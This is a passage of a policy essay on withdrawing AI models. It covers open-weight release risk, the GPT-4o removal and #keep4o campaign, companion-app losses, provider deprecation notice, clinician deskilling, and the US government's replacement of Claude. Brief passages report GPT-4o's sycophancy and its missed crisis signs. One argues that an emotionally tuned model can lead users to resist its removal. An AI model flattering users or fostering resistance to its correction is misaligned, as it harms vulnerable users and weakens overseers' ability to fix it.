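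Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident supported "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company depends on open models, but the difficulty was real. A hosted provider could reduce it by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions, but that would take time to arrange, and Hugging Face needed help immediately. However, a model that will analyze an attack for any user may also help attackers plan one.

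The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models in particular and relied mainly on comparisons with open-source software and open science.

### Why the NTIA chose monitoring, and what has changed

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act if necessary, but not restrict them yet. Its reasoning depended on marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing the weights would add to what already exists. To count, a risk had to satisfy three conditions:

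1. It is greater with public weights than with a closed model.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable models.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA concluded that the available evidence made it difficult to assess which risks met all three. Most research examined models that were already published and provided little evidence about how future models would behave. NTIA also recognized that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. Such late evidence can still lead to the rollback of a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it can influence only the next release.

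The third condition also doesn't limit the danger that builds up over many small improvements. If each new open-weight model is 10 percent better at some dangerous task than the best one already available, no single release adds much, but ten of them multiply the ability by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). The operators of the Susquehanna plant also raised power in small steps, but at each step they compared the stress on the steam dryer with a fixed limit as well as with the previous reading. NTIA warned that publishing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist. Turning that warning into a rule would require a fixed limit on dangerous ability, like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

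Open-weight models have since become more capable, and may have moved closer to the best hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months. A dangerous ability that appears in a hosted model could therefore be in public weights within a year, which gives governments limited warning.

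US policy has also changed. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the NTIA report in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another that lets the government get access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. The testing plan that the White House presented to companies that August left out American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the review as voluntary. In Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people familiar with the plan said it would cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. They said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

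The exemption makes some sense if hosted models are well ahead of open-weight ones, because new dangers would usually appear in the hosted models first. But review before release matters more for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. Reviewing an open-weight model after it has shown a dangerous ability would be too late to stop the spread of copies people had already downloaded.

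In August, Udinmwen (2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*) reported that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. By mid-October the government had still not published its testing framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Whether the harm fades as better models appear

A published model could become less dangerous over time even though copies of it remain. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can speed this up by replacing a harmful model with a safer one, in the hope that people will stop using the old one.

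How much a stronger model reduces the danger from an older one depends on the type of harm. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when defenders have nothing better. Once they have a stronger model, they can find and repair the same flaws, and the older model becomes less useful to attackers, at least against organizations that install the repairs. But if a synthetic voice was good enough to deceive a bank's staff in 2025, a better voice model does nothing to protect them, and the bank has to change how it identifies its customers.

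A replacement also has to do what people valued in the old model. Three months after withdrawing the larger VibeVoice model, Microsoft published a smaller one that produces speech almost instantly. But it generates about 10 minutes of speech, while the withdrawn model can generate 45 minutes with several speakers. Anyone who wanted long conversations had good reason to keep a copy of the old model.

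Old models can also gain abilities after release. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a model that only companies could run when it came out may later run on an ordinary computer. The danger increases if users replace an old open-weight model with a more capable one that is equally easy to misuse.

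Developers can't see who is still running a model they have published, so they can't measure how quickly the danger fades. Researchers are developing ways to mark weights and to trace one model's descent from another, which could help them estimate how far a model has spread. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, since they can help investigators identify a model but people can evade them with some effort.

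## How attachment to GPT-4o limited its removal

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so it could remove the model from ChatGPT whenever it chose. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and users protested. Many of them had a relational dependence on GPT-4o, meaning they were attached to the model and felt its removal as a personal loss. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it did not retire the model from ChatGPT for good until six months later.

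### Removal, restoration and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Old conversations reopened with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the programming interface (API).

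The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. They could soon find it under a setting for legacy models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI returned it to the main menu for everyone on a paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that these plans started at $20 a month. Free users did not get the model back.

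Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that use of the service had gone up since the launch (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*), so the protesters were probably a small minority.

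OpenAI then reduced GPT-4o's role in a less visible way. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently. In late September, after users had complained about odd replies from GPT-4o, Turley confirmed that tests of this system had begun. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he explained that ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and would name the active model if the user asked. People therefore kept GPT-4o for most purposes but could lose it when a conversation turned emotional.

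On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to switch models for tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company said it had since made its newer models friendlier and easier to customize. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was retired 641 days after its release and had been the default model for the first 451.

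The 0.1 percent figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT (an invented share), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with the choice. That 0.1 percent could also be hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. People briefed on the decision told the newspaper that OpenAI had another reason for removing the model, which its announcement did not mention. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models.

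Fifteen days is a short time to describe as plenty of notice. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days, and Platformer had argued in August for several months' notice, except where a model might cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI itself gave longer notice in May 2026, with 90 days for users of its o3 model and 30 days for users of GPT-4.5.

### What the protesters wrote

Much of the protest took place on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with whichever of ten categories applied. About 13 percent of the posts showed instrumental dependence, usually because the writer had built a workflow around the model. About 27 percent showed relational attachment, and 6 percent showed both. Nearly 59 percent fitted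 none of the categories.

These figures imply that almost half of the posts about practical reliance also expressed attachment. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss as a "huge blow". Others had named their companion and thought it could exist only on GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also tested whether individual complaints had turned into a campaign about users' rights because people felt that someone had taken a choice away from them. A program searched each post for certain words and phrases and scored it from 0, for no mention of lost choice, to 3, for coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". The program also looked for two kinds of protest: demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, and expressions of grief, friendship or betrayal.

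| Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of lost choice | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Any mention of lost choice | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Coercive words (31 posts) | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely to contain rights-based protest (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The ratio for relational protest was 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28), but this interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. The result fits Lai's hypothesis. People grieved for GPT-4o whether or not they mentioned choice, but they talked about rights more often when they felt that OpenAI had imposed the change.

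Lai acknowledges that the evidence is limited. The posts came from only 381 accounts on one platform over nine days, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate. The study can't show that losing a choice caused anyone to protest. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is close to making a claim about rights, so some of the association may come from vocabulary. The accounts averaged about four posts each, so a few prolific users could have written most of the 16 posts that combined coercive words with a rights claim.

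Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu wrote definitions for each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to apply them. The program classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyze, then identified each post's main theme, any reason given for keeping GPT-4o and any specific demand.

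About 40 percent of these posts gave a reason. Of those, 37 percent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31 percent the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equally good replacement. A post could count under two reasons. Only 11 percent cited personalized help or a shared history of working together, and most of those also mentioned trust or the relationship. Lai also found that attachment was more common than reliance at work in the first nine days, and that the two were often mixed.

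Users demanded more than the model's return. Demands appeared in 48 percent of posts. In 46 percent of those posts, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 21 percent, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the switching that began in September. Barely 1 percent included requests for compensation or similar remedies.

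Wu has not finished checking how reliable the coding is. So far a human researcher and five AI models have recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet run the same checks on the themes or demands, so those shares are less certain. Both studies also sampled people who had joined a campaign to save GPT-4o, so they give a good idea of what the campaigners wanted but can't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users agreed.

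### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman also scored empathy in their test conversations. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the mental health conversations, the newer models scored higher by a small but statistically significant margin.

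The study therefore doesn't support the claim that empathy declined, at least as a clinician might define it, but it is weaker evidence that users imagined the change. An AI model did the scoring, using a tool that Michael Keeman's company owns and nobody had yet validated against human experts. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to appear. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a short standard instruction to be warm and supportive, whereas many campaigners were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 inside ChatGPT. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and it adjusted later models in response.

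Keeman and Keeman suggest that people may remember a model by its best moments. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied somewhat more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have produced more answers that felt unusually perceptive. Its ability to recognize a crisis varied far more, but a user in crisis may not notice when the model fails to recognize it. This could explain why people would miss a model that was less safe for them. However, the researchers did not survey users, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, yet it did not attract a similar following. They attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a model for programmers.

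### Earlier losses of AI companions

People had mourned AI companions before. Replika is an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, and about 37 percent of the users in one Harvard Business School study described theirs as a partner. In 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play. The app kept working and the companions kept their names, but many users felt the company had in effect killed their companions. According to research that Lai cites, users saw the change as a betrayal by the company.

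Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down completely. Jaime Banks studied its users and found that they variously described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. How they coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. People who saw it as a personality that could move elsewhere sometimes tried to recreate it on another service. Those who saw it as part of the app were more likely to grieve for it as permanently lost.

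After GPT-4o's removal, the service carried on and users could still open their old conversations, but the replies were different, as had happened with Replika. What people were attached to was gone, as with Soulmate. Lai argues that many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, which left them little to do except press the company to restore it. Only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu analyzed were mainly about alternatives. Some people did try to take their companion elsewhere in the days before the final retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

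OpenAI should have known from the earlier cases that removing a model could cause grief, although it may not have thought of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, as a companion app. Its own researchers had also begun studying emotional reliance before the April rollback.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o in stages

A provider can limit the shock by withdrawing a model from some users or uses before others. Keeman and Keeman report that Character.AI, a companion service, banned users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. The ban covered the users the company had most reason to worry about, while adults kept access.

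OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o was also gradual, though the stages followed the type of customer and had no obvious connection to risk.

| Date | Access that ended or was due to end |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary use in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that followed ChatGPT's own |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom assistants built by business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | The first API version, from May 2024 |
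| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o in the API |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the April date, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives the January one. Organizations with custom assistants had 64 days from the announcement to replace the model, and a business may well need longer than an individual to test a replacement. Individual subscribers, including the people who had campaigned most openly about losing a companion, had 15 days.

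Determined users could also reach GPT-4o through the API, using their own software or someone else's app. But four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, programmers lost the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's, so the API no longer offered quite the same model. In March 2025 OpenAI had said that it planned to offer the improvements in ChatGPT's version as a fixed version for programmers. Wu found that it had still not done so by August 2026, when the newest fixed version available dated from November 2024.

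This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined, but some people were still campaigning eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal of 7 October by a supporter called BlueBeba, who asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive. BlueBeba had held a live video conversation with the model two days earlier, so the staged withdrawal had left it available to at least some of its supporters, who still had not given it up.

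The proposal to publish GPT-4o's weights would be cheap for OpenAI, which wouldn't have to run the model. Retired models are almost never deleted outright, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), so the company probably still has the weights. Publishing them would protect users from another removal, but OpenAI could not redirect sensitive messages sent to copies that people ran themselves.

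### Attachment as a harm and as a value

Some people see attachment to GPT-4o as a reason to remove it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, or about 1.2 million people by Platformer's calculation. OpenAI's main concern is exclusive attachment, when someone neglects their relationships, obligations or well-being. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations of this kind found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

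A month-long study by OpenAI and MIT provides similar evidence. Among 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure covers all of ChatGPT while GPT-5 was the default, so it doesn't measure how much attachment was due to GPT-4o. The clinicians' comparison is more direct evidence against GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

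Another argument concerns control over AI more than the welfare of individual users. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The model need not intend this. If a company trains a model partly on users' approval, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update, users may defend the model and make its faults harder to correct.

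Others think the attachment is valuable and that a provider owes users notice and a choice before taking it away. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* quotes a user named Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with helping him manage chronic pain and prompting him to repair his relationship with his parents. He called getting rid of the model "evil". Lai recommends that companies plan for the end of such relationships, such as by offering archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new model. Wu argues that providers should ask users before a major change, because users know things about a model that its provider doesn't, such as which uses a replacement will disrupt.

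Testimony like Estrella's deserves weight, but it comes from a biased sample. People whom GPT-4o helped can campaign for it, while those it harmed may not recognize the harm or may no longer be alive. OpenAI's measurements have the opposite bias, because the company counted undesirable answers and signs of unhealthy attachment but published no comparable estimate of how many people were better off for using the model.

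The two views differ more on how quickly to remove the model than on whether to remove it. Longer notice gives people more time to adjust, but it also lengthens their exposure to a model that may be harming them. If 0.1 percent of 800 million users chose GPT-4o each day, the 15 days' notice allowed roughly 12 million user-days of further use, and 90 days would have allowed 72 million. The faulty update of April 2025 is estimated to have had at least 290 million.

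By that measure, OpenAI could have justified a longer notice period in 2026. But the calculation counts all user-days equally, and the people who still sought out GPT-4o were probably more attached to it than the average user. For someone in a crisis, even 15 days could be too long. The September switching system offered a compromise because it could move the most worrying messages to another model immediately while everyone else prepared for the retirement. It would have been fairer if ChatGPT had announced each switch without being asked.

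OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025 because users were attached to it and its removal had disrupted their work. The restoration kept the model available for another six months, which affected exposure much more than the length of the notice did. OpenAI had already written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

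### Why the April rollback met less resistance

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic update in April 2025 prompted no campaign comparable to Keep4o. The obvious difference is that the update had been out for only a few days, while GPT-4o had been the default for almost fifteen months when GPT-5 replaced it. Wu cites a 12-week study in which 25 Replika users generally developed relationships with their chatbots gradually. Banks found that strong attachments can also form quickly as people confide in a companion, so a few days might have been enough for some users.

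Several other things differed as well:

| | April 2025 rollback | August 2025 removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A fault that users had complained about | The launch of a new model |
| What users got instead | The version they had used the week before | A model they did not know |
| Other models | Paying users could still choose them | OpenAI removed eight at once |
| Result | OpenAI completed it in about two days | OpenAI partly reversed it within five days |

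The second row is probably as important as the length of use. Users attached to GPT-4o got their familiar companion back in April but lost it in August. If OpenAI had left the sycophantic version in place for a year, rolling it back would have taken away the only version many newer users knew, and might have met the same protest.

Lack of notice can't fully explain what happened in August either. OpenAI removed eight models that day without warning, but the campaign took its name from GPT-4o, which had been the default. GPT-4o had far more users than the others, so it would have had the most defenders even if people were equally likely to become attached to any of the models.

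Advance notice doesn't prevent users from grieving for a model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw three Claude 3 models, and it withdrew them two months later. On 2 August, about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, with eulogies and a mock ritual to resurrect it. A few days later, a user in Lai's study wrote "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye" about a companion they had lost without such notice.

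## How work and skills come to depend on a deployed model

People who protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 had lost working routines as well as companions. An organization can depend on a model just as heavily even if nobody there is fond of it. Its programmers may have written software that relies on the model's particular behavior. Its staff may have lost the skills to do the work themselves, or never learned them. It may also have no other system to take over the work, or too few people to do it.

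Measuring dependence on a model requires finding out what happens when the model is gone, because two firms can use it equally but depend on it to different degrees. Suppose two accounting firms each send 10,000 invoices a week to the same model for sorting. One has already tested a second model and can switch in an hour. The other would need three weeks to rewrite its software, and until then its staff could sort only 4,000 invoices a week by hand. Losing the model would barely disrupt the first firm but would leave the second with a backlog of 18,000 invoices.

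### Software built around one model

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in each request. If the program uses a general name, the provider may switch it to a newer version at any time. Programmers can instead pin the program to a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Pinning protects a product from unexpected changes like the one ChatGPT's users experienced in April 2025, but only until the provider retires that version.

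After a model is retired, every request to it fails. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* is a typical warning from Make, whose customers link their apps into automatic workflows. Any workflow that still called Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 after that date would stop with an error.

The minimum notice that providers give varies considerably, as the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic show:

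| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5, 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2, 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview, 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

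OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave programmers only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models, and gave no reason in its schedule. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 with about six months' notice. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days each time.

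Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. A business that builds on Claude can therefore expect to move to a new model about once a year, with two months to make each move.

A replacement model may reject requests that the old one accepted. Some programs set a "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a program sets this to anything but the default. A customer who follows Anthropic's advice to replace Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 may have to delete the setting and try to get similar behavior by rewording the instructions.

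A replacement can also be as accurate as the old model and still cause trouble, because it makes different mistakes. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims, and the model gets 5 percent of them wrong. The staff have learned which kinds of claims it tends to misread, and they catch four-fifths of its errors by checking those, so 1 percent of all claims end up in the wrong place. The new model also gets 5 percent wrong, but it misreads other kinds of claims, and the old checks catch only a fifth of its errors. As a result, 4 percent of claims end up in the wrong place, even though the two models would score the same on an accuracy test.

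The US Defense Department began to replace Claude in early 2026. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate routines around Claude's weaknesses.

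Companies that fine-tuned a hosted model have more to replace. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model together with the original, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI will stop letting its remaining self-service customers fine-tune models on 6 January. A company that hasn't trained a replacement by then will have to rely on written instructions, find another supplier, or fine-tune an open-weight model, which no provider can retire.

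### Skills that weaken or never develop

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies only one study that directly tested whether clinicians perform worse without AI after exposure to it.

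That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The researchers used records from four Polish centers to compare colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software came into routine use with those performed without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

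The 19 doctors were all experienced. In examinations done without AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The software's arrival was still associated with a lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was not randomized, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. Doctors could also have used AI on the patients they thought most likely to have growths, which would have left fewer to find in the others. The doctors still had AI for some of their examinations, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done if the centers had removed it.

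In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of removing AI software. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 earlier colonoscopies each. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

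| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found polyps significantly more often with the software. After its removal, their detection rate appears to have stayed above its starting level, but the mix of patients had changed. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the doctors used AI, so they apparently lost none of their own skill.

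The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results also don't rule out a loss, since the lower end of the confidence interval would correspond to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the software was removed, too few to reveal much about any of them.

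The little evidence available suggests that trainees benefit from the software, although they might be expected to suffer most because they could come to rely on it before they learn to find growths unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied the later, independent work of six doctors and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. The software may teach beginners what growths look like by pointing them out.

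These results may not apply to other occupations. A doctor who uses detection software still has to steer the camera and look at the images. A programmer can ask a model to write an entire program and get little practice, so programmers may be much more likely to lose skills.

### The US government's ban on Claude

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, which made their dependence on it much easier to see. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told most agencies to stop immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of military systems, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

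Several civilian agencies found a substitute quickly. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had to move them by 6 March, a week after the president's order.

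The State Department's substitute was worse in at least one respect. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, and that users had less data available for a time. The earlier cutoff could matter a great deal to a diplomat asking about recent events but hardly at all to one polishing a letter. The difference in cutoffs doesn't measure how much less work people got done.

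A court paused the president's order on 26 March. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides technology to other agencies, then said it would restore Claude to its own chat service. The GSA started to bring the model back within four weeks of removing it.

#### Why the Pentagon needed longer

Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI had received contracts as large as Anthropic's, up to $200 million each, but Claude was the easiest to run on the Amazon cloud the Pentagon already used. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) quotes estimates that replacing it would take from three months to a year or more. Staff would have to rearrange the data they fed the model, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the new model worked as they expected.

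The Pentagon didn't know how much it depended on Claude. It had to ask its commands how much they used the model, and their answers wouldn't have shown how much they depended on it.

The Department of Defense had difficulty mostly because it had never prepared an alternative, rather than because it had given one up. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later called relying on a single model a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Installing another model was fairly simple, but the systems that used it then needed security approval. One contractor estimated that approval could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

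*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a March Reuters report in Air Force Times, describes how some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers missed Claude Code and expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. According to the report, Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and choosing targets, because those parts used instructions and workflows made with Claude Code.

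These accounts are direct evidence of dependence because they describe what people could no longer do. But they come mainly from anonymous staff and contractors, many of whom opposed the ban, and nobody measured how much the work slowed.

Some staff delayed switching away from Claude because they were still using it to create new automated workflows. One federal agency's information chief planned to switch slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. A long phase-out gives people time to switch, but it also lets them build more things they will have to replace.

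#### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon moved its deadline twice in about five weeks.

| Announced | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2026 | 27 August |
| 6 March | 2 September |
| 2 April | 29 September |

The March memo allowed exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

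Dependence on Claude doesn't explain all of the delay. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The Air Force's research laboratory sent contractors a notice on 9 July that gave them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products. Some contractors would have struggled to do so, because a company may not know that software it buys runs on Claude.

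Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Maven had switched months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The replacement took about seven months, well within the range estimated in February. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributed the delay beyond August to Claude's presence in several systems.

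Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company had replaced Claude in Maven, so both had reason to call the change a success. They may still be right about October, because the complaints date from March, when people had just been told to stop using Claude and had few alternatives.

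One official gave Vincent a very different account in September, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, for lacking agents and connections to email and other software, so the comparison reflects the platform more than the models on it.

#### Losing a model without notice

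Anthropic's customers had no phase-out in June 2026, when the U.S. government imposed export controls on the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company said it would disable both for everyone. Anthropic's retirement schedule suggests it had released them only about four days earlier, so few customers could have built much around them. Both models are now available again.

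A user can depend on a model from the first day, though, if nothing else is as capable. Later in June, parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the United States and its closest intelligence allies were then warning that the most advanced models could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defenses against them. Losing such a model could be serious for a team that defends networks, even one that hasn't yet built routines around it, because attackers may have something similar.

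### When dependence shrinks

Dependence on a particular model doesn't always grow. The Pentagon used Claude more and more until February 2026, but no longer needed it by October because it had brought in competing models. Michael told Fortune (2026) in March that he wanted several suppliers on the same terms, for redundancy. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to leave any one of them, as long as staff keep their software working with more than one model. If each team builds its workflows around its own preferred model, the department will depend on several models instead of one.

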